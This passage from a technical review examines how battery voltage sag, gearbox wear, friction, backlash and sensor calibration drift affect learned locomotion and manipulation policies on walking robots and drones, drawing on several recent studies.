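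When a motor brakes a joint, the back-EMF adds to the supply voltage, which widens the torque envelope, but the motor also pushes current back towards the battery. Shin and colleagues charged Hound's motor battery to 81 V instead of its maximum of 84 V to leave room for that current. *OmniXtreme* (2026), a study of acrobatic humanoids, adds a training penalty on braking power in the knees, which landings load heavily.

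### Slow discharge and sag

Battery voltage falls over minutes or hours as the charge runs down, and it stays down until someone recharges the battery. It also sags whenever the battery delivers current, because the battery has internal resistance, but it mostly recovers when the load is removed. The Go2 that Ségas and colleagues tested walked for 174 minutes before its battery was empty, whereas a humanoid's battery can lose almost a third of its voltage during one jump.

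*Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren, 2026) models the two effects separately for a 38 g drone with a single-cell battery. The modeled voltage falls in proportion to the total work the motors have done, and it also sags in response to the load over timescales from 0.02 to 6 seconds. Adding a term that deepens the sag while the load is rising cut the typical voltage error from 50 to 32 mV on flights not used for fitting.

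With their fitted coefficients, sag lowers a full 4.20 V cell by about 0.6 V within roughly 15 seconds when all four motors run at full power. Discharge lowers the voltage by only about 3 mV per second, so it would take more than three and a half minutes at full power to match the sag.

Voltage sag can also make itself worse, because a drive that has to deliver a fixed amount of power draws more current as the voltage drops, and the extra current lowers the voltage further. Delivering 2 kW takes about 39 A at 51 V and 57 A at 35 V.

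### One battery for all the joints

In most walking robots all the motors share a battery, so one leg's effort reduces the torque available to the other.

Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, modelled the effect for a task that demands a lot of power. Their robot, a PM-01 humanoid with steel hooks in place of hands, jumps up to a set of monkey bars, swings along them and drops to the ground. At each simulation step of length Δt, the battery voltage V changes according to

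V_next = V + (Δt / T) (V_target − V)

V_target = V_nom − k S

S is the sum of the absolute torques of all joints. The nominal voltage V_nom is 51 V, the sag coefficient k is 0.0375 V per N·m, and the time constant T is 0.1 seconds. V_target cannot go below 30 V. Before limiting the torque, the simulator multiplies each motor's stall torque and no-load speed by V / V_nom, which is the ratio r in the envelope formula.

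Suppose the robot pushes off with one leg and the summed torque jumps from near zero to 204 N·m. V_target is then 43.35 V, or 85% of nominal. Meanwhile the other leg swings forward with its knee at 70% of its no-load speed. Although the load on the swinging knee hasn't changed, its available torque falls from 30% of stall torque to 27% after one 20 ms policy step, 21% after 100 ms and 16% after 300 ms.

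The model estimates battery current from torque, but the two are not proportional. A motor that holds a load without moving needs a large current in its windings but draws little power from the battery. Battery voltage would therefore sag less than the model predicts when a robot hangs still from a bar, and more when it moves quickly at the same torque. Ongan and colleagues tuned the parameters until the simulated voltage matched recordings of real jumps, so the model is probably most accurate for jumping. It is cautious for slow, heavy work because it overestimates the sag.

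Training also penalised the policy whenever the simulated voltage fell below 40 V, which takes a sustained total torque of about 293 N·m. The researchers varied k by up to 50% in either direction each time a simulated robot was reset. They first trained separate expert policies for jumping up, swinging and jumping down, and gave them the simulated battery state. The policy that runs on the robot learned to imitate these experts and then trained further. It receives joint readings, body motion, a goal and lidar scans, but never the voltage.

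On the real robot, the total mechanical power of the joints peaked at 2.11 kW during the jump up to the bars, and the battery voltage fell as low as 34.7 V. That is 68% of nominal, so by the envelope formula a motor at 70% of its no-load speed would have had no driving torque. The penalty evidently discouraged low voltage but did not keep it above 40 V.

Before the researchers added the battery model, the jump drew enough current to cause a brownout, in which the supply voltage drops so far that the robot's electronics reset or switch off. With the model and the penalty, they saw no brownout in any hardware trial. The robot completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15 trials on three ladders. In the one failure, a hook did not reach the next bar after a successful jump.

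Fifteen jumps without a brownout are encouraging but still compatible with a true brownout rate of up to about 18%. Ongan and colleagues don't report how often the robot browned out before. They also didn't test the battery model without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the policy avoids brownouts because it learned how weak the motors become or because training penalized low voltage directly.

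Hound powers its motors from one battery pack and everything else from another, so a hard push by the motors cannot reset the computer by pulling down its supply voltage. The motors still lose torque, because all twelve share a pack.

### Batteries in earlier simulators

Researchers working on walking robots appear to have only recently begun simulating batteries that sag under load. Tan and colleagues' 2018 motor model for the Minitaur includes battery voltage, but its equations don't lower the voltage when the motors work hard. Miller and colleagues' simulator left out the power supply, so their paper doesn't support the claim, made in a 2026 study of high-speed running, that they modelled battery voltage inside the control loop on Spot.

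Drone researchers modeled battery effects earlier. According to Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, the simulator for Swift, a champion-level racing drone described in a 2023 paper, linked a battery model driven by power use to rotor speed.

### Voltage lost at sustained high speed

The straight-line envelope overestimates the torque available from a motor that runs fast under load. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, corrected it for BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg quadruped built for sprinting.

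Engineers describe the voltage in such a motor by two components that rotate with the magnets. The q component drives the current that produces torque, and the d component lies along the magnets' field. Drives commonly hold the d current at zero, and simpler models assume that the d voltage is zero as well. But the windings have inductance, so keeping the torque-producing current flowing in a spinning motor takes a d voltage of

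V_d = −N v L I_q

where N is the number of magnet pole pairs, L the inductance and I_q the torque-producing current. This voltage grows with both speed and torque. Because the two components are at right angles, the limit applies to their combined length:

V_d² + V_q² ≤ (0.95 V / √3)²

V is the 60 V supply, and the factor 0.95 is a safety margin. Whatever V_d takes up is no longer available to V_q.

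Suppose V_d takes up 40% of the voltage limit when the motor runs at 70% of its no-load speed. V_q can then reach √(1 − 0.4²), or about 92% of the limit, which leaves about 22% of stall torque instead of the 30% that the straight torque-speed line gives. If the supply also sags by 15%, about 12% is left, compared with 15% on the straight line. The gap narrows because a motor that produces less torque also needs less V_d.

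Tao and colleagues also reduced the simulated torque at high current, where the motor's iron core saturates. They trained the policy in two stages, first up to 6 m/s and then up to 12 m/s, and kept each new speed command within 1 m/s of the robot's current speed. In a second simulator, the policy reached 12.4 m/s, compared with 11.7 m/s for one trained with the straight-line envelope and 11.0 m/s for one trained with fixed torque and speed limits. Replacing the gradual speed commands with random ones also lowered the top speed to 11.0 m/s, so the gradual commands mattered at least as much as the envelope.

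On hardware, BlackPanther2 ran at up to 13.2 m/s on a treadmill. Outdoors it peaked at 11.65 m/s and covered 100 m in 11.67 seconds. The researchers did not run the policies with simpler envelopes on the robot, so the 0.7 m/s gain from the d component was shown only in simulation. The outdoor run is better evidence that the refined envelope fits the real motors, because measured torques and speeds stayed close to the simulated ones even near the limits.

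In *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026), the robot ran above 10 m/s for 86 seconds with its main motors close to the edge of their envelope throughout. Heat shrinks the envelope during such a run, mainly by raising the winding resistance.

### The voltage behind published limits

A torque-speed limit describes a motor at a particular voltage, and published limits don't always come with one.

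| Robot | Where the limits come from | Voltage they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hound (Shin and colleagues) | motor specification sheet | a term in the formula; the battery started at 81 V |
| Booster T1 (Chen and colleagues) | measured torque-speed curves | not given with the measurement |
| Spot (Miller and colleagues) | fitted to recorded runs | whatever the battery supplied during those runs |
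| BlackPanther2 (Tao and colleagues) | motor equations | a constant 60 V, less a 5% margin |
| PM-01 (Ongan and colleagues) | nominal limits, rescaled at every step | 51 V, lowered by simulated load |

The omission matters most when the measurement used a full battery or a laboratory power supply, which holds its voltage under load. Hound's motor pack, with 20 cells in series, supplies 70 V when each cell is down to 3.5 V, about 14% less than the 81 V it started with. A limit calculated for 81 V would overstate the torque on the sloping edge by 14% of stall torque, even before any voltage sag.

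Limits fitted to data from a running robot, like Spot's, already include the voltage sag typical of those runs. They will be too high for a robot with an emptier battery and may be too low for one with a full battery.

Engineers can correct a published limit if they know the voltage at which it was measured. They scale the stall torque and no-load speed by the voltage ratio and leave the flat torque cap unchanged, since it protects the motor and doesn't depend on the battery. If they don't know the voltage, the safest course is to measure the torque-speed curve again at the lowest voltage the battery will reach under load.

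### Reading voltage, penalising sag or capping commands

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a policy should receive the battery voltage. They used a drone whose firmware already compensates for a falling battery by driving the motors harder, much as a current-controlled drive does in a leg. The firmware can't compensate further once the motors reach full power. By default, the software also caps the thrust the policy may request, which leaves a reserve for balancing.

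Three kinds of policy were trained with the simulated battery. The first kept the default cap of 0.73 N, and the second had a cap of 0.92 N. The third also had the 0.92 N cap, and it received the battery voltage, averaged over about 10 seconds.

| Test on the real drone | Default cap | Higher cap | Higher cap and voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error on a circle at 3.84 m/s | 14.3 cm | 8.5 cm | 7.2 cm |
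| Time for a 20-lap race | 106.2 s | 99.8 s | 95.2 s |

At an easier speed of 3.36 m/s, all three policies had errors of about 4 cm. At 4.08 m/s, the policy with the higher cap but no voltage reading did worse than the one with the default cap, while the one that received the voltage did best. Raising the cap gave most of the improvement in the table, but at the highest speed it helped only with the voltage reading.

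In a simulated control experiment, feeding the policy a constant 3.95 V gave about the same result as no voltage input, which supports the idea that the voltage reading itself helped. In another simulation, a drone with a full battery tracked the circle much worse when its policy received voltage recorded from a weak battery, so a faulty voltage reading can degrade a policy that relies on it.

The results come from a drone, which can use all its available thrust for seconds at a time in a hard turn. A walking robot's joints reach their torque-speed limit for only part of each stride, so a voltage input may help less. No comparable experiment on a legged robot has settled the question.

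Still, slow discharge seems a good reason to include battery voltage in a walking policy's inputs. Current-controlled drives compensate for a low battery as long as the robot moves gently, so the policy cannot infer the battery's state from recent motion until a joint has already failed to produce its commanded torque. A filtered voltage reading provides that information earlier, and most robots already measure voltage.

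A voltage reading is less useful against sag, because the policy's own commands cause the sag within a few control steps, and the reading drops only after the joints have applied the torque that caused it. Penalising low voltage in training teaches the policy to avoid the movements that cause sag, and the robot needs no extra sensor input.

However, the penalty assumes a particular battery, because the monkey-bar simulator always starts the voltage sag from 51 V. By its equations, a voltage of 34.7 V corresponds to a sustained total torque of about 435 N·m. If a partly discharged battery rested at 45 V, the same torque would take it to 28.7 V, below the simulator's minimum. Training randomly reduced the motors' torque and speed limits by up to 20%, which prepares the policy for weaker motors but not for a battery closer to a brownout.

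Capping commands is the simplest protection and works with any policy, but it gives up the performance that the drone gained from a higher cap. A fixed cap also has to suit the weakest battery, so it leaves torque unused on a full one. Software could avoid this by lowering the cap as the measured voltage falls, and by limiting the total torque of all joints rather than each joint's torque, since the total drains the shared battery. The policy would need to train with such a cap, or the cap itself would be a hardware state outside its training range.

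## Joint wear, friction and backlash

Charging restores a weak battery and rest cools a hot motor, but a worn joint stays worn until someone replaces or adjusts a part. Wear within the written limits is a potential triggering condition rather than a fault, and the policy has to work for months or years on a robot that becomes less and less like the simulated one.

### What wears, and what the policy notices

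Many robot arms and humanoids use strain wave gears, also sold as harmonic drives. An elliptical bearing, the wave generator, turns inside a thin toothed cup, the flexspline, and presses the cup's teeth into a rigid ring. The gear gives a large reduction in a small space, and when new it has almost no free play.

Wear changes the friction in a gearbox and increases backlash as the teeth lose their shape. It also softens the transmission, so the joint twists further under the same torque. Tendons and belts stretch, which adds slack and shifts the joint's zero position. The motor and gears may also deliver less torque for the same current.

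How much of this the policy can detect depends on where the encoder sits. An encoder at the joint, after the gears, measures the leg's angle directly. An encoder on the motor measures the motor's rotation, which software divides by the gear ratio to estimate the joint angle.

| Change | Reading from an encoder at the joint | Reading from an encoder on the motor |
|---|---|---|
| More friction | joint stops away from the expected angle | the same |
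| Backlash | small jumps when the load reverses | almost normal, but the leg is off by up to the gap |
| Softer transmission | slower, springier response | almost normal, but the leg sags under load |
| Stretched tendon or belt | like backlash and softening together | almost normal, but the leg's angle is wrong |
| Less torque | joint sags under load | the same |

### A worked example

The knee from the earlier examples carries 10 N·m with a gain of 40 N·m per radian, so without friction it rests 0.25 radians from its target. With friction, it can stop wherever the requested torque is close enough to 10 N·m for friction to make up the difference. If friction is 2 N·m, that is anywhere between 0.20 and 0.30 radians from the target. If friction doubles to 4 N·m, the range widens to between 0.15 and 0.35 radians, about 11 degrees across.

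Where in the band the joint stops depends on the direction of its last movement. A knee that has just sunk under the robot's weight stops near 0.15 radians, because friction helped to hold the load, while one that has just straightened stops near 0.35. A weak motor always makes the joint sag, but the error from friction changes sign, so no fixed correction to the target angle removes it.

The joint controller on its own lets the joint stick and stay there. A policy that keeps correcting can make things worse. Ignore the load, and suppose that friction is 4 N·m while the joint is still but 2 N·m once it moves. The policy wants a two-degree correction and keeps shifting its target until the joint breaks free, which happens when the target is 0.1 radians away. The drop in friction then lets the joint overshoot. Without damping, it travels

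2 (F_s − F_c) / Kp = 2 (4 − 2) / 40 = 0.1 radians

where F_s is the friction at rest and F_c the friction in motion. The joint has moved almost six degrees instead of two. The policy shifts its target the other way, and the same thing happens in reverse. Control engineers call such a self-sustaining oscillation a limit cycle, one of the topics of Olsson (1996), in *Control Systems with Friction*. Damping shortens the jumps, and if friction at rest is no higher than friction in motion, there are none.

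Backlash can cause a similar oscillation when the joint carries little load, for example while a leg swings. The motor has to cross the gap between the gear teeth before it can push the leg, so each correction arrives late, and the motor has picked up speed by the time the teeth meet.

A softened transmission has a fairly small effect on a walking policy with low gains. Suppose the encoder is on the motor and the gear's stiffness falls by 96%, from 4,000 to 160 N·m per radian. The controller's virtual spring acts in series with the gear, so with a gain of 40 N·m per radian, the leg's overall stiffness drops by only a fifth, from about 39.6 to 32. For an arm with a gain of 2,000, the same wear would cut overall stiffness by almost 90%. The low gains common in learned walking therefore hide much of the gear wear, but they don't hide friction.

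### What gearboxes lose over running hours

A fall of 96% has been measured. *A Preliminary Experimental Study on the Effects of Wear* (2022) tested two strain wave gears of the same size from different suppliers. Researchers in Turin ran both on a test bench within the manufacturers' load limits and measured how far each twisted under torque, once at the start and four times during the test.

| Change from new to worn | Gear A | Gear B |
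|---|---|---|
| Stiffness near zero twist | −69% | −96% |
| Largest twist during the test | about +33% | about +141% |
| Main damage | between wave generator and flexspline | flexspline teeth, causing backlash |

Both gears lost most of their stiffness near zero torque, which a leg joint passes through whenever its load reverses. Gear A softened mostly in the first half of the test and then barely changed, while gear B got worse faster towards the end. They wore differently despite nearly identical specifications and the same load history, so a training range fitted to one supplier's gear could be far off for the other's.

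*Accelerated Life Test and Performance Degradation Test of Harmonic Drive* (2025) tested five harmonic drives, each with a rated output torque of 50 N·m, until they broke. Three ran at 100 N·m and cracked after 6.0, 7.6 and 8.0 hours. A fourth ran for two hours at 100 N·m and then at 75 N·m, and cracked after 8.3 hours in all. The fifth ran for two hours at each of those loads and then at its rated 50 N·m, and lasted 166.9 hours.

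In all five drives, stiffness fell roughly linearly with running time, and faster under higher load. Backlash grew, with large fluctuations, and levelled off in the drive that ran at rated torque. Friction showed no trend. Efficiency, the share of the ideal output torque that the drive delivers, fell slightly until the flexspline cracked, then dropped sharply.

The hours don't convert directly into a robot's working life, because the motor side turned continuously at 2,000 revolutions per minute, while a robot's joint stops, reverses and rests. With a reduction of 75, the output turned at 160 degrees per second. The order of the faults is more useful than the hours. The drives became softer and looser well before they failed, but their friction did not indicate that failure was coming.

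### A cold robot can look worn

Friction also changes in other ways, in large part because of temperature. Grease is stiff when cold and thins as it warms. *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* (Bauer, Neher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a 50 °C difference changed friction parameters by 40 to 60%.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics*, measured friction in two harmonic-drive joints of an industrial arm, from a cold start until the temperature stopped changing. Cold joints had more friction, mainly at high speed. In the elbow-side joint, friction fell most in the first hour of running. Friction changed less in the wrist joint, which loses heat more easily.

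*Modeling and Experiment Design for Identification of Wear in a Robot Joint* (Bittencourt and Axelsson, 2014) describes accelerated wear tests in which unknown variation in temperature and load changed a joint's friction more than wear did. A technician who measures high friction on a cold morning may therefore replace a healthy gearbox. Warm grease can also hide the extra friction of a worn gearbox.

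Measuring friction at different speeds can help distinguish the effects of wear from those of temperature. Zhou and colleagues rely on earlier experiments in which wear appeared first at low speeds, where the metal surfaces touch, while temperature acts mostly on the grease that separates them at higher speeds. They scored each joint by how far its low-speed friction was from its healthy average, with 4 as the limit of normal. The elbow-side joint scored 3.1 cold and 3.9 warm without a load, but 23 cold and 33 warm with a 2 kg load, so load affected the score far more than temperature did.

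But they did not test a worn joint. They used load as a stand-in for wear, arguing that both change how the tiny rough spots on the metal surfaces touch. This means an arm that picks up a payload also looks worn by this measure. The test only works if the arm is empty, and a standing robot's leg joints always carry load.

Measuring the grease temperature would remove much of the confusion, but standard industrial robots have no sensor for it. Bauer and colleagues estimated it from a temperature sensor on the gearbox housing and a model of how friction heats the grease and the grease heats the housing. On a large gearbox with a reduction of 185, the estimate was off by 1.3 °C on average. In one run the grease stayed about 10 °C hotter than the housing, so the housing temperature alone would be a poor substitute. Most of these measurements come from arms and test benches with large reductions.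 The low-ratio joints of small quadrupeds have less friction, so cold grease probably matters less there.

### Learned policies on changed joints

OpenAI's robot-hand projects of 2018 and 2019 were early attempts to deal with backlash. Tendons moved the hand's joints, and the researchers simulated backlash during training, along with random variation in many other properties. They did not vary backlash alone on the real hand, so its contribution to the results is unclear. The real hand also broke during the work, which shows that such training and testing can be hard on a delicate machine. The breakage is little evidence of how a policy copes with gradual wear, because a repaired hand has partly new hardware.

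Other researchers train walking robots to keep walking with a locked or unpowered joint. Such a fault calls for a different gait that shifts load to the other legs. A joint that still works at 85% strength may need only a larger margin in its target angle, so success in one case doesn't imply success in the other.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, tried to prepare a policy for hardware changes that its simulator cannot represent. Their robot, TOCABI, is a 180 cm humanoid that weighs about 100 kg and has harmonic drives with a reduction ratio of 100. They reason that changing a mass, a friction value or a motor constant in a simulator has the same effect as adding a torque to each joint that varies with the robot's pose and movement. Randomizing these parameters can only produce the extra torques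 that the simulator's equations allow, and those equations usually leave out effects such as the drop in friction as a joint starts to move or the lag between torque and twist in a harmonic drive.

A small neural network therefore generated the extra torque. It took the state of the simulated robot as input and output a torque of up to 50 N·m for each joint and a force of up to 80 N on the body. The network was untrained and got new random weights each episode, so the policy faced a different pattern of torque errors every time. Half of the simulated robots received no extra torque, because the policy needed some undisturbed robots to learn a proper gait.

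The researchers compared this with two other ways of training. One was ordinary randomization, which varied link masses and rotor inertia by 40%, motor constants by 20%, and joint damping, ground friction and several other properties. The other applied random forces during training and varied the motor constants by 20%. All three methods included random delays. In a second simulator, they commanded 0.8 m/s and measured the average speed:

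| Simulated joints | Randomization | Random forces | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Damping and friction at the top of the randomized range | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Added spring of 250 N·m per radian | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The high-friction row is the closest to a worn or cold gearbox. The randomized policy lost 60% of its speed there, even though its training had included joints like these. The random-network and random-force policies each lost about 13%, so the random network was no more robust to friction than plain random forces.

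It did better only with the added spring, which is a poor model of wear. The spring pulls each joint back towards its starting angle, whereas a worn transmission becomes softer. The spring is also very strong. At 0.2 radians from the starting angle, it already pulls with 50 N·m, the most the random network could add in training.

The randomized policy may also be a weak baseline. With normal joints, it averaged only 0.42 m/s under a steady command of 0.8 m/s. Another test in the same paper, also in the normal simulator and at 0.8 m/s, reports a typical speed error of 0.20 m/s for the same policy. These results are inconsistent, since the first implies an average shortfall of 0.38 m/s, and the paper does not explain the difference.

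On the real robot, all three kinds of policy walked in the laboratory and followed speed commands about equally well. The researchers then fitted different feet, which added 3 kg to each leg, mounted extra batteries of about 3 kg each on the body, and had the robot walk at 0.4 m/s over a soft gym mat 6 cm thick. They tested three separately trained policies per method. All the randomized policies fell, all those trained with the random network crossed the mat, and those trained with random forces had mixed results.

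This is a real gain in robustness, but the changes affected mass and ground contact and left the joints as they were, so the test didn't cover wear. It also combined the new feet, batteries and mat, so it doesn't show which change made the randomized policies fail. The method may not carry over to backlash, because the torque in a joint with backlash depends on which side of the gap the teeth last touched. The random network's input is only the current state, so it can imitate the effect of that history at best roughly.

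### Whether a motor-strength range resembles wear

Many training pipelines prepare controllers for weak joints by multiplying each motor's torque by a random factor, often between 0.8 and 1.2. Cha and colleagues used this range for both comparison methods. This scaling represents changes in the torque constant well, and the range easily covers both the 6% that magnets lose in a hot motor and a modest error in the manufacturer's value for the constant. Factors above 1 do not represent wear, because wear does not make motors stronger.

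Drawing a torque factor from a range models friction poorly. If the controller requests 10 N·m at the knee and friction is 2 N·m, the leg gets 8 N·m while it straightens, a factor of 0.8. While the knee bends under load, friction helps the motor and the joint holds up 12 N·m, a factor of 1.2. The factor therefore moves from one end of the range to the other within a single step, whereas training usually draws one factor and keeps it for a whole episode. The factor also depends on the load, since the same friction changes a 40 N·m torque by only 5% but can cancel a 2 N·m torque entirely.

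A motor-strength factor represents backlash and softening even less well, because they affect the timing of torque rather than its amount. In the five harmonic drives that ran until they broke, stiffness and backlash changed throughout, while efficiency, the measured property closest to a strength factor, hardly changed before the cracks. Training a policy only with varied motor strength therefore prepares it for the symptom that appeared last in those gears.

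The ranges that Singh and colleagues used for HRP-5P come closer. For each joint, they drew a constant friction of 2 to 8 N·m and a viscous friction, which grows with speed, of 0.5 to 5 N·m per rad/s. A joint moving at 1 rad/s could therefore lose 2.5 to 13 N·m. Friction in the middle of that range could change by half as the gearbox warmed up and still stay inside it. The ranges came from rough measurements, and nobody has reported running the policy on worn gears.

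Widening the range of motor strengths used in training isn't a safe fix. Cha and colleagues trained policies with torque constants randomized by 10%, 20% and 30%, and scaled most of the other randomization ranges along with them. Forward speed errors in the normal simulator were 0.35, 0.20 and 0.27 m/s, respectively. They chose the 20% setting because it tracked commands best on an unworn simulated robot. That criterion is sensible for a new robot but wasn't meant to match a worn one.

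### Compensating below the policy

Engineers can also correct for friction in the joint controller, without changing the policy. The controller estimates the torque that friction will absorb and adds it to the commanded torque. Olsson's thesis uses such an estimator, called a friction observer. Madsen's *Joint Dynamics and Adaptive Feedforward Control of Lightweight Industrial Robots* (2020), a collaboration with the arm maker Universal Robots, uses a friction model that updates itself as wear and temperature change the joints. This improved the prediction of joint torque by 84% but reduced path-following error by only 20%, probably because the arm's feedback controller was already correcting most of the error.

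Friction compensation could help a learned policy by keeping the joint's behavior close to what it was in training. But if the friction estimate is too high, the excess torque pushes the joint in the direction it is already moving, which can start an oscillation. The policy should therefore train with compensation switched on and with errors in the friction estimate, since those errors are part of the robot's hardware state. Neither thesis tested a learned policy, and friction compensation does not correct backlash.

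### Missing long-run data

The gearbox studies measured wear but did not test learned policies, and the policy studies changed the robot by means other than wear. The closest evidence comes from Hwangbo and colleagues, whose policies kept working on ANYmal for three months, but they did not report how friction or backlash changed over that time.

None of these studies plots a robot's success rate against its running hours. Doing so would require testing the same unchanged policy on the same tasks every few hundred hours, and measuring friction, backlash and stiffness each time at a recorded temperature. Without that data, nobody can say whether a policy trained with 2 to 8 N·m of joint friction keeps working for a gearbox's whole life or only its first year. The gear tests suggest that the answer will differ between suppliers and that stiffness and backlash deserve at least as much attention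 as friction, but they don't show how much wear makes a particular robot start to fall.

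## Sensor drift and lost calibration

When sensors drift or lose calibration, the policy acts on wrong readings, even though the robot may be mechanically sound. Engineers usually train policies with random errors added to the readings, but those errors average out, while the error from a lost calibration persists.

### Noise, bias and drift

A joint reading is the true angle plus two kinds of error:

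q_obs = q + b + n

The noise n changes with every reading and averages zero, while the bias b stays the same from one reading to the next. Drift is a bias that changes slowly, over minutes or months. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), a framework for simulating robot failures, treats noisy sensors and bias drift separately for this reason. A correct reading that arrives late causes a different error, due to control latency.

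Averaging reduces noise but not bias. If the noise of up to 0.01 rad in *LocoWM* is uniform and independent at each step, a typical reading is off by about 0.006 rad, and the mean of 50 readings, one second's worth, by less than 0.001 rad. An offset of 0.035 rad stays the same however many readings are averaged. Training on zero-mean noise therefore teaches a policy to react less sharply to single readings, but gives it no reason to correct a constant error, because the training readings were right on average.

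In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) encountered sensor drift with a Unitree G1 that had to perform a 43-second Japanese festival dance. The policy received an estimate of the robot's position, and that estimate drifts on real hardware. If it drifts 10 cm to the left while the robot dances on the spot, the policy steps to the right to correct an error that doesn't exist. Shehata trained one version of the policy with ordinary noise, then continued its training with errors that also drifted.

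The new version looked worse in simulation. Its reward fell from 40.3 to 35.4, and it strayed 0.52 to 0.62 m from its planned position because it had learned to rely less on the position estimate. On hardware, the old version had finished the dance only on a foam mat, with someone steadying the robot by hand. The new one danced unaided on a hard floor for 22 seconds, then fell while standing on one leg.

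This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the floor, the operator and the session all differed. Shehata also switched off the drifting errors for every later version. Those versions continued from the drift-trained network and used smaller leg movements. Two of them danced for 9.7 minutes without a fall. In recordings of the long routine, the robot ended about 1.5 m behind where it had started.

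### Joint encoders

An encoder measures a joint's rotation from a zero position that has to match the joint's mechanical zero. Sloppy assembly, wear or a replaced part can leave an offset between the two. Backlash also causes an error in the measured angle, but its size depends on the direction of the load.

Ongan and colleagues varied each motor's zero position by up to 0.035 rad (2 degrees) when training the monkey-bar humanoid. An offset of 0.035 rad at the hip puts the foot of a straight 0.6 m leg about 2 cm from the position calculated from the encoder readings. The same offset at the knee, 0.3 m above the foot, can add another centimetre. A 60 mm circle fits inside the robot's steel hooks, so the thinnest bar, 20 mm across, has 20 mm of clearance on either side when centred. A 0.035 rad offset at the shoulder would move the end of a 0.6 m arm by about 21 mm, slightly more than that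 clearance.

Robot arms need accurate calibration for precise tasks. An offset of 0.5 degrees (0.0087 rad) moves a gripper at 0.7 m reach by about 6 mm, which rarely matters for picking up a mug but can make an insertion fail.

The offset also enters the torque. The joint controller computes its error from the reading, so the PD law becomes

τ = Kp (q̂ − q − b) − Kd v

and the torque at a given true angle is wrong by Kp b. The speed term is unaffected, because a constant offset doesn't change how fast the reading moves. With the gain of 40 N·m per radian from the earlier knee example, an offset of 0.035 rad gives an error of 1.4 N·m, 14% of the 10 N·m that holds the robot up. One of Shehata's walking controllers uses a knee gain of 300, which gives 10.5 N·m.

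A joint that is free to move settles at the wrong angle, which removes this torque error. If something blocks the joint, the error persists. When both feet are planted on the floor, they can block the leg joints, and the legs then push against each other. An arm holding a fixed handle is also blocked, and with a gain of 2,000 N·m/rad, an offset of 0.5 degrees produces about 17 N·m.

Lu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Constrained Lower-Limb Joint-Offset Calibration for Humanoid Robots*, simulated a walking policy on the AGIBOT A3 humanoid with 3-degree offsets in its leg joints. They compared its path with that of a correctly calibrated robot. Over a run, its feet and pelvis were both typically about 1.2 m off, so the robot was evidently following a different path rather than misplacing its feet under its body. It stayed upright in all 35 trials, but straying that far would be dangerous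 on a narrow walkway, even if it is only a nuisance on an open floor.

Small offsets also add up in position estimates. Legged robots often estimate their movement at each step from the joint angles of the leg on the ground. A constant error of 1 mm per step adds up to 100 mm over 100 steps, whereas random errors of 1 mm typically add up to 10 mm. Lu and colleagues added hip-pitch offsets to a recorded walk and found that the estimated height drifted by 1.04 m per degree of offset, as if the robot had walked 60 m up a one-degree slope.

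Encoder drift can also make a policy that places its feet using a terrain map look up the ground height in the wrong place, because the policy calculates the foot's position from the encoder readings. *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) tested two policies with a fixed offset added to all joint readings. The policy that looked up heights around the trunk got worse much faster than the one with distance sensors on the feet, which measure the ground at the foot's actual position.

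### Inertial sensors

A gyroscope with a bias registers a turn when the robot is walking straight. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) added a bias of 0.3 rad/s (17 degrees per second) to the turning rate about the vertical axis for a Go2 walking at 0.5 m/s. In all 16 episodes, the bias prevented the robot from walking, rather than only making it curve to one side. The test shows that one bad input among dozens of good ones can disable a policy, but not that such failures are common, since a bias this large would be unusual for a gyroscope in good order.

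Errors in the measured direction of gravity are more subtle. If the sensor is tilted by one degree, a level floor looks like a one-degree slope, and a policy that corrects for it leans the robot by one degree. On a humanoid with its centre of mass 0.8 m above the floor, that moves the centre of mass 14 mm towards the edge of the feet. The shift has little effect while the robot stands on both feet but matters more when it balances on one.

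*HuB* (2025), a study of extreme balancing poses, argues that the uniform random noise common in training doesn't resemble real orientation errors. It instead uses an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each error starts from the previous one and tends back towards zero, so the error can stay on one side for a while. *HuB* adds this noise to the orientation before computing many of the policy's other inputs from it, so they all become wrong together, as on a real robot. It leaves out the drifting position estimate.

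### Force and touch

The zero can also shift in wrist and ankle force-torque sensors and in joint torque sensors. If a wrist sensor reads 2 N with nothing touching the hand, a controller that should press with 5 N will press with 3 N or 7 N, depending on the sign of the error. An error of 1 N·m in a shoulder torque sensor corresponds to an error of about 1.4 N at a hand 0.7 m away. Drives that measure and correct their own torque, like ANYmal's, reproduce the sensor's error in the torque they apply.

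Technicians can reset a force sensor's zero while the robot's hand hangs free, but they must subtract the weight of the hand and its tool, so the correction becomes inaccurate when someone changes the tool. The soft surface of a tactile sensor also wears, so the same touch gives a different signal after some months of use.

There is less evidence on how such drift affects learned policies. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) lists the zero and linearity of torque sensors among the calibrations that affect robot data, but its policy experiments varied only the joint zeros, because these enter the policy's input most directly.

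### Correcting a hand error by sight

A policy that receives only joint and inertial readings cannot directly observe that a foot is 2 cm from the position calculated from the encoder readings. If a camera shows both the gripper and the object, a policy can use the image to correct a position error. For example, if an encoder offset leaves the gripper 6 mm to the left of a handle, the policy can move the gripper right until the gap is gone.

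Whether this works depends partly on how the policy expresses its commands. The Maniformer team compares two identical robots in the same pose, one reading 30 degrees at a joint and the other, with a bad zero, 34 degrees. To move the joint by 5 degrees, a policy that outputs absolute angles must command 35 on the first robot and 39 on the second. A policy that outputs changes in angle commands 5 on both, because the offset cancels:

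(q_next + b) − (q + b) = q_next − q

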